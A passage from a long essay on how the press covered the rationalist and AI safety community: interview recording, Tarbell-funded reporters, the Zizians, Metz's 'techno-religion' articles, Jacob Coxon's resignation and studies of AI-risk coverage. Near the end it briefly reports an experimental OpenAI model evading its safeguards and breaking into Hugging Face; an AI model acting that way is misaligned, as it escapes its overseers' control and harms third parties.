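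Some members of the community wanted more protection than this. One suggested recording every interview, or asking for the reporter's recording, with permission to publish it, and called this "on the record in both directions". Two published conversations between Zack Davis and Metz, from March 2024 and August 2025, show what a source can gain when the reporter has to answer questions too. But a commenter on Young's advice pointed out that a recording can also mislead, since someone can cut "I wouldn't say" from the start of "I wouldn't say I'm very interested in cars". Another replied that the source could publish the full version, which would discredit whoever made the cut, at least among people who know the source.

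Another idea was a public list of reporters, with links to what each source had said and what the article had printed. Sceptics asked who would check the people making the list, and pointed out that a list can mislead by omission, as an article can. Defenders answered that many of the worst faults are visible in the articles themselves, so readers could follow the links and judge. In May 2025, Young tried a simpler version on LessWrong, a thread where each comment named one journalist and readers voted on whether to trust them. The thread received 33 comments.

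A list like this could do some good because it rewards careful reporters, which refusing everyone cannot do. But it could also become a list of sympathetic reporters. One member of the community who favoured talking only to honest journalists added the condition that "honest" must not come to mean "agrees with us about what's important". That condition is hard to enforce by vote, because a vote does not show whether voters valued the reporter's accuracy or opinions.

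### Paying for reporters

Choosing among reporters helps only if there are enough of them. In early 2025 Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI newsletter Transformer, estimated that only about 20 journalists in the world covered AI full time and about 100 part time. Effective altruists' usual answer to such a shortage was to fund more people to do the work.

They had an early model in Future Perfect, a section that the news site Vox started in 2018 with money from the Rockefeller Foundation to cover the sort of problems effective altruists care about. Piper wrote about AI risk there for years before her story on OpenAI's exit agreements. Future Perfect also ran into the main difficulty of outside funding. In 2022 it accepted a grant from Bankman-Fried's family foundation for a reporting project, then paused the project when FTX collapsed.

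The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, launched in 2022, pays for reporters at many outlets rather than running a section at one. Its *Fellowship* page describes a one-year programme in which fellows take a three-month remote course on AI and journalism, meet for a week in person, and then work in a newsroom from September to May. The stipend for the 2025 fellows was $50,000. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* counted seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025. Their hosts have included Bloomberg, Time, The Guardian, NBC News and the Los Angeles Times. Sixteen is a large number if only about 20 reporters were covering AI full time, which helps explain why both supporters and critics take the programme seriously.

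Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants, records about $26 million given to the center by 11 funders as of October 2026. Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, gave 89 percent of it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on AI risk, gave 8 percent. civictech.guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* also lists ACX Grants, the grant programme of Alexander's blog, as a funder. Alexander is the community's best-known critic of the press, and this support came three years after the Times article about him.

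Tarbell also publishes Transformer, whose main funder is also Coefficient Giving. Hashim was previously head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* states the newsletter's view that there is a "non-negligible chance" that AI will soon transform society, and some chance that it will pose risks to society as a whole, but does not claim to know how likely either is. Funders do not choose stories or see them before publication, and the newsletter discloses the relationship when it reports on a funder. Staff may not own shares in the companies they cover.

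These rules cover money more thoroughly than friendship. Transformer discloses a reporter's romantic and financial ties but says it will not disclose friendships. Newspapers commonly have similar rules. But in AI safety, researchers, funders and company employees often know one another socially, and a friendship could influence a story as much as a small shareholding.

Transformer is funded by the movement, but it follows the usual newsroom rules on permissions, quotations and drafts rather than the movement's norms. It is willing to talk to sources off the record first and then discuss which remarks they will put on the record. This is almost exactly the arrangement Young asks for, so a reporter can accept his terms without giving up the usual rules.

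The community has smaller outlets too. *Journalism* lists a January 2025 episode of AXRP, an AI safety podcast, on which Hashim discussed AI journalism. It also lists a series of articles by Mordechai Rorvig in Foom, an online magazine, on subjects including military AI and whether research into self-improving systems has become dangerous.

### Do the funders buy a point of view?

The main dispute began on 15 October 2025, when NBC News published *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits*. The article reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas in the company's legal battle with Elon Musk, and that they regarded the demands as intimidation. A Tarbell fellow wrote the story, and one of the groups in it, the Future of Life Institute, helps to fund Tarbell.

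In *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, an article for the news site Semafor, Tani (2025) reported that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC about who paid for the reporting, rather than the reporting itself, and that NBC had quietly added a disclosure. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, called it telling that OpenAI was attacking independent journalism "instead of addressing the factual findings". An executive at another outlet that had worked with Tarbell thought OpenAI was looking for a conspiracy.

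OpenAI was right about the disclosure, because readers of a story about a company's critics should know that one of those critics helps fund the reporter's salary. The connection has no bearing on whether the nonprofits received the subpoenas. It was also fairly minor, since the Future of Life Institute accounts for less than 1 percent of the money in Manifund's database. A story comparing OpenAI with Anthropic would pose a larger conflict, because Tarbell's main funder has had close personal and financial ties to Anthropic.

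The Washington Examiner made the broader charge that donors were paying to place reporters who would amplify their fears. It reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. It listed stories about chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, data security, cheating, bigotry in AI models and data centres' energy use. It also noted that NBC had taken on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs. Dossier, a partisan newsletter, made the same charge in *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, which called the programme a "Fear Factory".

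The review does not show that the money changed what fellows wrote, because it did not compare them with other reporters. Anyone covering AI in 2025 would have written about regulation and chatbots. The list of topics also fits the supposed motive poorly. Bigotry in AI models and the energy use of data centres are mainly the concerns of people who think effective altruists worry too much about extinction, so stories about them would do little for a donor who wanted to spread fear of a machine takeover. The Examiner acknowledged that fellows also wrote some positive articles and that host newsrooms checked their work like anyone else's.

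A funder can influence coverage without seeing a draft, because it affects how many people cover AI, which of them get a start and what they learn in three months of training. Tarbell says it chooses fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". Understanding and alignment may be hard to separate, since someone convinced that AI could soon match people at nearly everything may think that a sceptic has failed to understand it. A new Tarbell employee, writing in a personal capacity, said that one of the press's failings was dismissing such AI as marketing hype. A reader replied that scepticism was a perfectly valid opinion and that excluding it would make journalism less accurate. The employee called this "really fair pushback".

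Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, praised Tarbell's journalists in a review on Manifund. He wrote that they were often less experienced than others who had contacted him, but that they had read the paper, asked critical questions and made far fewer factual errors. He considered their articles better, and said he did not mean that they agreed with him. He is a donor to Tarbell and works in the field it covers, so his praise is not independent, but researchers are well placed to notice errors about their own work. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had written a lot about how the press misleads its readers, was less enthusiastic. He thought that journalism in general needed to improve and that Tarbell could use more money, but he was unsure that AI reporting needed more investment.

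Tani, Semafor's media editor, thought the fellows had produced newsworthy stories, some favourable to AI and some critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. But with trust in the media at a record low, he advised editors to think twice about accepting reporters paid by an organisation with an ideological point of view. Semafor had hosted a Tarbell fellow but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. A leading thinker on the ethics of nonprofit media declined to give Tani an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

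AI companies fund media too. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reports that the company promised the American Journalism Project another $5 million, plus $3 million in technology credits, over two years. That money supports local news in general, so it is only loosely comparable to a fellowship for AI reporters. OpenAI's purchase of TBPN, a daily technology talk show, is a closer parallel. Semafor's *OpenAI's talk show acquisition points to the industry's image problem* (2026) gives the reported price as in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, many times what Tarbell has received from all its funders. OpenAI promised TBPN editorial independence, just as Tarbell promises it to newsrooms. TheWrap's *Why OpenAI Bought Tech Talk Show TBPN* suggests the show is unlikely to embarrass OpenAI because it does not do investigative reporting. A promise of independence means more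 to an NBC reporter, because NBC's editors do not answer to the funder.

### The $10 million fund

In October 2026 Tarbell announced it would give at least $10 million to news organisations by the end of 2027. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, its earlier grants totalled about $400,000 over four years and ranged from $1,000 to $20,000 each. Most new grants would be between $50,000 and $500,000, and a few projects might receive millions.

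The first two were $250,000 to the Power and Influence team at NPR, the American public radio network, and $480,000 to *Machine Gods*, a twice-weekly video podcast by Casey Newton and Kevin Roose that NPR was launching. The "right to warn" signatories had given Roose their story in 2024.

Neither host sounds like someone hired to spread alarm. They call their approach "AI realism". *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026) quotes them saying they have "always resisted being doomer journalists", because reporting that leaves room only for panic can make people feel hopeless. They also promised to take warnings from AI company employees seriously, and invited two safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired to join the second episode. An AI safety funder would probably welcome both positions, so the choice of hosts is consistent with Tarbell's stated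 wish to support a wide range of perspectives but does little to test it.

Crosson described two barriers against interference, one between donors and Tarbell and the other between Tarbell and the newsrooms it funds. Tarbell publishes the names of donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. Roose told Semafor that Newton had worked with Tarbell before, through the newsletter Platformer, and that Tarbell had not interfered. According to Creative Writing News, Newton also helps judge Tarbell's smaller reporting grants. Nothing suggests that Newton had a say in the podcast's grant, but a listener would want to know about the overlap, which shows how few people work in this field.

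The Tarbell Center has also become careful about whose money it takes. In September 2026 it returned the $28,650 it had raised through Manifund, a trivial sum compared with the new fund. It did so because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who ran FTX's sister trading firm and pleaded guilty to fraud.

*Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists the subjects that Tarbell most wants to support, starting with holding the leading AI companies to account and investigating lobbying and campaign finance. The list also includes China, the labour market and AI's "transformative potential". It does not mention the foundations and nonprofits that pay for AI safety work, which Politico and The Washington Post had investigated in 2023. A newsroom could still propose that subject before applications close on 11 December 2026, and a grant for it would be better evidence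 of Tarbell's independence than any statement about firewalls.

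## How reporters described the community in 2025 and 2026

Two deaths in January 2025 led to crime reports that mentioned the rationalists. Curtis Lind, an 82-year-old landlord, died of stab wounds in Vallejo, California, on 17 January. Three days later David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, died in a gunfight after a traffic stop in Vermont. The people prosecutors charged had ties to a small group that outsiders called the Zizians, after Ziz, the online name of a blogger who had once socialized with Bay Area rationalists.

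### The Zizians

The Associated Press called the group "cultlike", and news reports linked it to six deaths. The number is right, but a reader who sees "linked to six killings" will probably assume that members killed six outsiders. Four of the dead were Lind, Maland, and a Pennsylvania couple whose child was an associate of the blogger. The couple died of gunshot wounds at the end of 2022. The other two belonged to the group's own circle. Lind shot one of them in November 2022 while he was under attack by several people, and the other died in the Vermont gunfight.

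The group's relationship with the wider community was harder to report. The blogger, Ziz LaSota, had attended events run by CFAR, the Berkeley workshop group, and mixed rationalist ideas about decision theory with radical veganism and a home-made theory of the brain's two hemispheres. But in November 2019 LaSota and three others, all masked, protested against CFAR and MIRI outside a retreat in Sonoma County, where police arrested them. WIRED told this history at length in February 2025. Readers of shorter reports could easily learn that the Zizians came out of the rationalist community without learning that they had treated its main organisations as enemies for more than five years.

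It was fair for reporters to ask what pushed some people in the community to extremes. Cade Metz of The New York Times asked this in October 2025, in a recorded conversation with several current and former members, and mentioned the Zizians and Sam Bankman-Fried. Jessica Taylor, who used to work at MIRI, recalled people around 2016 and 2017 talking as if they had a special mission to save the world and had to modify their own minds to accomplish it. Taylor thought such talk might lead someone looking for a mission to do drastic things. This plausibly explains why a few members became extreme, but it explains violence less well, since many other people heard the same talk and hurt nobody.

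LessWrong's usual advice, to refuse reporters or at least record every interview, suited this story badly. It was meant to stop reporters from twisting people's opinions, but after a killing, acquaintances of the suspects may have facts that nobody else can supply, such as when the group broke away and who had warned others about it. If they stay silent, reporters can't easily tell readers that the break happened. Several people who had known LaSota did talk, including Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR.

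The criminal charges were narrower than many of the headlines. Articles that called LaSota the leader of a murderous cult went beyond what any prosecutor had yet set out to prove. LaSota, whom Maryland police had arrested with two others in February 2025, faced trespassing and weapons charges there, not a murder charge. In August 2025 federal prosecutors in Vermont obtained a murder indictment against the surviving suspect in the gunfight and said they would seek the death penalty. California prosecutors had charged another person with murdering Lind, who had been due to testify about the 2022 attack.

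### A temple in Berkeley

That August Metz turned to the community's campus. Metz (2025), in *The Rise of Silicon Valley’s Techno-Religion*, described Lighthaven as "a temple to the pursuit of artificial intelligence and the future of humanity". He mentioned its stained-glass windows, its stone fountains and its tallest building, Bayes House, which takes its name from an 18th-century mathematician and philosopher. (Thomas Bayes was also a Presbyterian minister, which would have suited the article rather well.)

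The press had compared the community to a religion since at least the "Rapture of the nerds" headline of 2012. Metz's article added new material by covering the Secular Solstice, a winter gathering at which rationalists sing and give speeches about humanity's future. The comparison is reasonable for a ceremony with songs, but the word "temple" fits the purpose of the Lighthaven campus less well. Calling the campus a temple to the pursuit of more powerful AI suggests that the people who meet there support that pursuit, when many of them want companies to stop it.

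Two other writers soon made the religious comparison harsher than it had been in the passage about the temple. The Nerd Reich's *Tech cult compound rises in Berkeley* quoted Metz's opening beneath a prison photograph of Bankman-Fried. In that opening, Metz wrote that the group believes AI "can deliver a better life if it doesn't destroy humanity first", which is a fair summary of what many members think. *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025), a summary that a reader posted in October under the article's own title, reported that Metz had described a "cult-like group" who expect AI to become a benevolent or malevolent god. A hostile newsletter and one reader are a small sample, but both took the religious comparison as the main point.

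The religious frame also applies to many people who are not rationalists. Later that month AP News' *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI* (2025) collected religious remarks from leading figures in the industry, ranging from fears of humanity's destruction to hopes of merging with machines. In May 2026 Metz also wrote about a wider group, in an article on how AI researchers received the Pope's warnings. *Building a machine God* (2026), a blog post, quotes the article, including his interview with Jeremy Nixon, a co-founder of a San Francisco "hacker house" whose early gatherings attracted researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Nixon said he had met a generation of scientists who shunned traditional religion in favour of technology. If people who are eager to build AI also talk this way, a religious tone cannot distinguish those who fear catastrophe from those who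 don't.

### "An argument based on faith"

In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*, eight days after the Lighthaven article appeared, the blogger Zack Davis (ZMD) questioned Metz about its wording. Davis had also interviewed Metz in 2024.

Davis first objected to Metz's phrase about the rationalists' "near-religious concerns about A.I." He thought Metz could have cut "near-religious" without losing information. Metz answered that members of the community used the same language, or stronger. Metz had a point, since Davis had compared dreams of a technological utopia to religious stories of salvation in a diary he kept at 17, though he added that the dreams were more plausible. Metz also said his readers were laypeople who might otherwise take a prediction of extinction at face value and imagine ChatGPT itself attacking them.

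Metz went further in the audio commentary that accompanied the article. He said that many people in Silicon Valley expect AI to match the human brain soon, "even though we have no hard evidence that will happen", and continued, "It's an argument based on faith." Davis objected that these people had written hundreds of thousands of words giving their reasons. He told Metz that he could disagree with those reasons, quote experts who rejected them or even accuse the writers of deluding themselves, but that saying they relied on faith was different.

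Metz replied that "we don't know how to get there". He said people point to trend lines and make arguments, and some predict a machine that matches the brain within a year or two, but nobody has a method for building one. This is a good objection to a confident short-term forecast, because extending a line on a chart assumes that somebody will solve problems nobody has solved yet. Davis agreed that the gap existed but denied that an uncertain argument is a leap of faith. Metz answered, "I didn't say that," although the transcript has him using the words "leap of faith" a minute or so earlier.

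Davis then offered an example of measurement. METR, a research group that tests AI models, estimates how long a task would take a skilled person and then finds the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. That length had been doubling roughly every seven months. Suppose a model can manage two-hour tasks:

- After 14 months, or two doublings, it can manage tasks of eight hours, about a working day.
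- After about 30 months it reaches 40 hours, a working week.
- After about 44 months it reaches 160 hours, roughly a working month.

The trend partly supports both men. Someone who extended it from August 2025 would not have expected month-long tasks within "a year or two", so Metz was right to be wary of the shortest forecasts. But they would have had reason, based on tests of existing systems, to expect very capable machines within several years. By late 2026 leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, roughly in line with the trend.

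Metz answered that the same group had found that AI tools slow programmers down. In that experiment, 16 experienced developers working on software they knew well took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. The two results are compatible, because one measures what a model can do alone on a self-contained task, while the experiment tested whether the tools of early 2025 helped experts on familiar code. A reporter would do well to mention both. But Metz was disputing a forecast with contrary evidence, which is how people argue about an empirical claim and not how they usually argue about a creed.

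Metz also said that trend lines sometimes slow or stop, and that these were "logarithmic, they're not exponential". Davis called that an important point, but "logarithmic" is wrong for METR's trend, which doubles every seven months and is therefore exponential. It looks like a straight line only on a chart with a logarithmic axis. Metz may have been thinking of a different curve, on which each equal improvement in a model takes several times as much computing power as the last.

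Davis's other example was Geoffrey Hinton. Metz had been the first to report that Hinton was leaving Google. Hinton has said his own impression is that the existential risk is above 50 percent. Newspapers often print his lower figure of 10 to 20 percent, which allows for the opinions of colleagues who are less worried. Davis pointed out that Hinton had clearly not got this view from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. Metz replied that he had pushed back on Hinton in his reporting, and that many of Hinton's own students disagreed with him.

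Hinton's alarm shows that a person can come to worry about AI through a career in neural networks, without Lighthaven or its ceremonies. Other experts with similar knowledge reject the danger, so his alarm does not show that it is real. Metz's strongest answer was that the rationalists had nevertheless "driven a lot of what is happening", and that readers should know about them. One of Davis's commenters thought Metz ignored whether the arguments were true, but agreed that the influence of a little-known internet movement on DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic was a legitimate story.

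Metz could have told that story without the word "faith". He could have told listeners that nobody knows how to build such a machine, that some measurements suggest rapid progress and that experts disagree about where it will lead. He said nearly all of this to Davis, who told him that it would have been great in the article. Sceptics who say that human-level AI is unlikely to come soon because nobody knows how to build it are also making a forecast from incomplete evidence, and Metz did not describe their forecast as faith.

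One reader of the interview suggested that the phrase "near-religious" offends rationalists more than it would offend most Times subscribers. Many subscribers are religious, and to them the phrase might mean that a concern is morally demanding, is about the end of the world, or is shared by a close community. Metz therefore may not have meant to call the concern ridiculous, though this defense is weaker for his audio commentary, where he directly contrasted faith with "hard evidence".

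Other readers told Davis to stop giving Metz material. Davis kept going, and in October he met Metz again with Taylor and Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's former president. Metz, who was writing a book about the community, thanked them for talking to him. He said that someone refused almost every day, and he called such refusals cult-like. Vassar said they were a response to mistreatment. Metz's inference is weak, since people have declined to help him simply because they disliked an earlier article, as Scott Aaronson did in 2021. But the remark directly shows how the policy of silence looked to the reporter it most often targeted.

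### A book launch and a charge of fraud

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that argues for halting the development of superhuman AI. Metz had been preparing a profile of Yudkowsky for the Times, and early that month he asked Davis to help check facts, but Kevin Roose wrote the profile instead. Davis suspected that Yudkowsky had been willing to talk to Roose but not to Metz. Metz declined to comment when Davis asked. If Davis was right, Yudkowsky had chosen his reporter by refusing to talk to Metz. The headline over Roose's article still compared him to a religious figure, calling him AI's "prophet of doom".

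Choosing which reporters to deal with went worse at a launch event in Los Angeles. Taylor Lorenz, an independent journalist who covers technology and internet culture, wrote in her newsletter that the book's publicist had invited her and confirmed her place, then withdrawn the invitation because she was too critical of Silicon Valley. She called Yudkowsky and Soares "anti-AI grifters". *I Hate Journalism’s Culture Of Casual Calumny*, a published reply, quotes her account at length and accepts that she had every right to tell it. Its author thought the organisers had been "very silly" and were practically asking for bad coverage.

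The episode is odd because the book accuses AI companies of endangering everyone alive, and a reporter known for criticising technology billionaires might have seemed a natural guest. The only account of the organisers' reason comes from Lorenz, who says the publicist gave it to her. If that account is accurate, the organisers were screening reporters for friendliness to the industry rather than for careful reporting.

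A grifter, however, takes people's money by pretending to believe something, so the charge needs evidence of pretence. Yudkowsky has been warning about AI for more than two decades, since long before the subject was profitable, and a person can be badly wrong for that long without being a fraud. Lorenz had good evidence that the organisers treated her rudely, but the passage quoted in the reply contains no evidence that the authors doubted their own argument. She also told her readers, "I don't cover the nuances of the AI industry much".

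The reply treats the word as an example of a wider habit of "casual calumny", meaning journalism that prefers accusation to explanation and takes every available swipe at a disliked group. It says writers do this to show that they are on the right side. That is a guess about motive, and a simpler guess is that Lorenz was reacting to having just been publicly snubbed. The criticism of her wording doesn't depend on either guess.

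### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. In a warning that drew more attention than any before it, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared Coxon's resignation with earlier ones. Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic in February 2026 had drawn about 1 million views in two days, and Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Coxon's passed 100 million within days. One person can account for many views, but PBS reported that the posts had reached more than 100 million "people", and Lichtenberg wrote of 100 million "accounts" a few paragraphs after giving the figure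 as views.

Reporters disagreed about what to call Coxon. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) used "whistleblower" in its headline, while The Information's headline was *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*. Axios reported that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", responding to a common suspicion that AI companies' staff talk about extinction because it makes their product sound powerful.

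Neither label fits well. A whistleblower normally reveals hidden wrongdoing, while Coxon's post was mainly a forecast that others had made for years. But he also made a factual claim about what people inside the companies believe, which colleagues could confirm or deny. Fortune (2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees publicly backed parts of his account. One, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, wrote, "Jacob is correct here". According to Lichtenberg, Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent and said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Another safety researcher there called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Readers therefore had decent evidence of what some senior staff think, which is different from evidence that they are right.

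Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development. A former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty.

Lichtenberg's main explanation for the difference was timing. When Hinton left Google in 2023, few people had a grievance against AI. By September 2026, 64 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent were worried about electricity prices. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first three months of the year. This probably made politicians readier to criticise AI companies, but it is a less convincing explanation for a hundred million views. Someone can oppose a data centre because of the electricity bill and still think talk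 of extinction is nonsense. Sharma had also resigned just as opinion was turning, and his post got about a hundredth as many views.

Columbia Journalism Review points to a more closely related event, OpenAI's disclosure in July that one of its experimental models had evaded its safeguards and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Lawmakers of both parties called for investigations, and more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. Readers already had this recent example of AI hacking when Coxon wrote that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything.

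Lichtenberg also considered a less flattering explanation, the availability cascade. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed this theory, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people encounter it, and each person who repeats it adds to the effect. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he was right. Zvi Mowshowitz, the rationalist blogger, described the same weeks as a preference cascade, in which people start to admit a belief they already held privately once they see others do so. If he is right, the alarm revealed existing opinions and should last, whereas an availability cascade could fade when the repetition stops. Hubinger and his colleagues seem to fit Mowshowitz's theory, because they said they already believed the warning, but the millions of strangers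 who read the post may not have.

### Where the warning came from

About a week after the resignation, The Wall Street Journal profiled Coxon. Josh Marshall, the founder of Talking Points Memo, told his readers he was struck to read that Coxon had spent his formative years in various parts of London's rationalist subculture before moving to the United States.

Marshall was uncertain about the dangers of AI and said so. He had become "increasingly stuck", however, on how many prominent people in the field belonged to effective altruism, rationalism or longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today. He considered the popular versions of these movements a mixture of absurd and nonsensical ideas, and the fact that so many of the people giving warnings came from them gave him "a lot of pause". He then set a limit on his own argument: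 "But we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine." ("ERL" is his abbreviation for the three movements.)

A version of his worry is sound. The same warning from ten people is much weaker evidence if they learned it from the same essays and friends than if they each reached it separately. Coxon and Hubinger are not fully independent witnesses, since they worked at the same company and Hubinger had earlier been a researcher at MIRI. Hinton came to the subject by another route, so his warning adds more evidence than one more rationalist's would.

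But someone persuaded by the argument first might well join the rationalists afterwards, because for years they ran most of the places where a person worried about AI could find others who took the worry seriously. Counting how many of the alarmed are rationalists cannot establish which came first. It would help to know whether Coxon was already worried when he met the community, and what he saw at Anthropic that he could not have read on LessWrong.

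Marshall was ruder about rationalists than Metz had been in his audio commentary, calling them "dorks" who had somehow secured the rights to Descartes's label. But he told readers plainly that his low opinion of the movement did not settle the question about the technology, whereas Metz had encouraged readers, with his phrase about faith, to think that such an opinion did.

### Investors with their own microphones

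Three days after Coxon's announcement, the podcast All-In released an episode called "AI Kills Everybody or Doomer Psyop?" "Psyop" is short for psychological operation, a campaign to manipulate what people believe. The podcast's four hosts are venture capitalists who favour rapid AI development with little regulation. Their conversation opens Columbia Journalism Review's December 2026 feature on the technology industry's own media.

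David Sacks, an ally of President Trump, complained that the media were calling Coxon a whistleblower and asked, "what evidence has he brought forward that we didn't have?" This was a fair criticism of the label. The hosts then held themselves to a much lower standard. Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that Coxon belonged to a broad effort to sink the AI industry, and Jason Calacanis asked whether he was "a rogue agent". Sacks said that the groups involved wanted to shape public opinion so that the government would create a federal department of AI.

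The charge is partly true. AI safety groups openly campaign for regulation, and Politico had traced their funders' money through Washington in 2023. But nothing in the exchange that the magazine quotes ties Coxon's resignation to such a campaign. The charge also contradicts the older suspicion that he had answered in Axios, because one post could not easily be meant both to inflate the value of AI companies and to destroy them.

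The *All-In* hosts' distrust of the press sounds much like the rationalists'. When reporters from The Information asked for interviews over the years, Sacks predicted on air that the result would be "a hit piece", and Calacanis agreed. Another reporter from the site later sent them the critical comments she had gathered and asked for corrections or a response, and Calacanis and Palihapitiya replied with poop emojis. Black concluded in *The 'All-In' Hosts Make the Leap from Investors to Influencers* that they had used the show to "snatch back the mic from a critical press".

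The resemblance is mostly in vocabulary. Davis spent hours with a reporter he distrusted, sent him a long letter explaining how rationalists use probability, and published the transcripts so that others could judge. Yudkowsky refused most interviews but offered to explain his subject off the record. Both wanted the press to describe an argument more accurately. The hosts of All-In can do without the press because they have their own audience, and the same is true of others Columbia Journalism Review discusses. OpenAI owns the talk show TBPN, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has committed billions of dollars to AI companies, produces The a16z Show.

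Rationalists complained that Metz made the danger from AI sound like a superstition, while Sacks complained that reporters were taking it too seriously. When the Hugging Face break-in alarmed the public, Jordi Hays of TBPN expressed an attitude close to the one Coxon had resigned over, telling listeners that wherever there is fear, "there's also an opportunity for commercial solutions to the problem".

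In 2020 rationalists and tech investors looked like one camp, because investors such as Balaji Srinivasan supported Scott Alexander in his dispute with the Times over his surname. AI policy now divides them, with investors fighting rules that many rationalists want. When someone from either group complains of a "hit piece", a reporter has to find out whether that person is worried that the article will distort an argument or that it will describe an investment accurately.

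## Did the distrust change how AI risk was reported?

The quarrel plainly affected the people in it. Scott Alexander left his job, and strangers shared Cade Metz's home address. It is much harder to establish whether it also changed what ordinary readers learned about AI risk, partly because the claim can mean several things:

| What the distrust may have done | What should follow if it did |
|---|---|
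| Refusals changed whom reporters quoted. | Reporters quote few AI safety researchers from outside the companies, and fewer after the advice to stay silent spread in 2021 and 2022. |
| Hostility turned attention from the argument to the people making it. | Articles about rationalists dwell on parties, money and religion more than articles about other people who give the same warning. |
| Poor access made articles less accurate. | Articles contain more factual errors when the main sources refused to talk. |
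| The community's own outlets and funded reporters made up for the loss. | Those outlets explain the argument well, and readers overall are no worse off. |

Any of these could be true without the others. If a careful source refuses an interview, the article can lose that person's view and still contain no errors. A writer given generous access can still report on a source's social life, as a New Yorker writer did when he described Katja Grace's dinner party.

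No published study appears to measure the distrust itself, for example by counting how many AI safety researchers decline interviews or by comparing the resulting articles with the ones that might have appeared otherwise. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), which combines millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews of AI professionals, describes the body of large-scale research on how people discuss AI as still relatively small. Most of that research is content analysis, in which people or language models sort articles into categories. Content analysis can provide only indirect evidence about distrust between reporters and their sources.

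### How often the news mentions catastrophe

Before ChatGPT, leading American newspapers hardly mentioned the idea that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, studied 208 articles about AI that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Only a few mentioned such a threat. The word "superintelligence" was almost absent, and writers who used it tended to criticise the idea as unrealistic. The most common complaint, in 53 percent of the articles, was that AI did not work well enough.

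The near silence may not be a result of the quarrel, although the period began less than five months after Metz's article on Slate Star Codex. The three newspapers were writing less about AI in general than they had in 2019. A dispute with bloggers also can't explain why even mass unemployment, a popular fear of the 2010s, came up in only five of the 208 articles.

Within months of ChatGPT's launch, news sites were publishing more articles about AI, and a larger share of them mentioned danger. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) draws on 5,846 articles from 18 popular free news sites, published in the six months before the launch and the six months after. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. A program labelled the kinds of situation described in sentences about AI, and the share of articles with at least one label for danger,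 such as risk, crime or deception, rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent.

Two people then read 200 of the danger sentences from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31 and 67.5 percent. Much of the increase came from specific worries such as fraud, but sentences about unspecified threats also roughly doubled.

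The advice to refuse interviews after FTX collapsed did not keep AI risk out of the news. ChatGPT appeared in the same month as the advice, and over the next six months the number of articles grew more than sixfold and their tone became more alarmed. The advice may have affected who appeared in them.

Extinction was still a minority subject. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify the 16,312 articles that reported some harm from AI and to sort the harms into categories. Existential risk, which included loss of control as well as extinction, appeared in about 1,180 articles, which was 7.24 percent of those reporting harm and roughly 3 percent of the whole collection. Among the articles reporting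 harm, societal risks such as job losses and political deception appeared in 50.6 percent, and environmental harm in 1.86 percent.

These figures are rough. Across all its categories, the model scored only 0.60 out of 1 when checked against human judges, although the researchers reported only the categories it detected best. Their software also failed to retrieve most of the articles it tried to collect, often because of paywalls. The sample therefore probably includes too few articles from newspapers such as The New York Times, which is a serious gap for studying this dispute.

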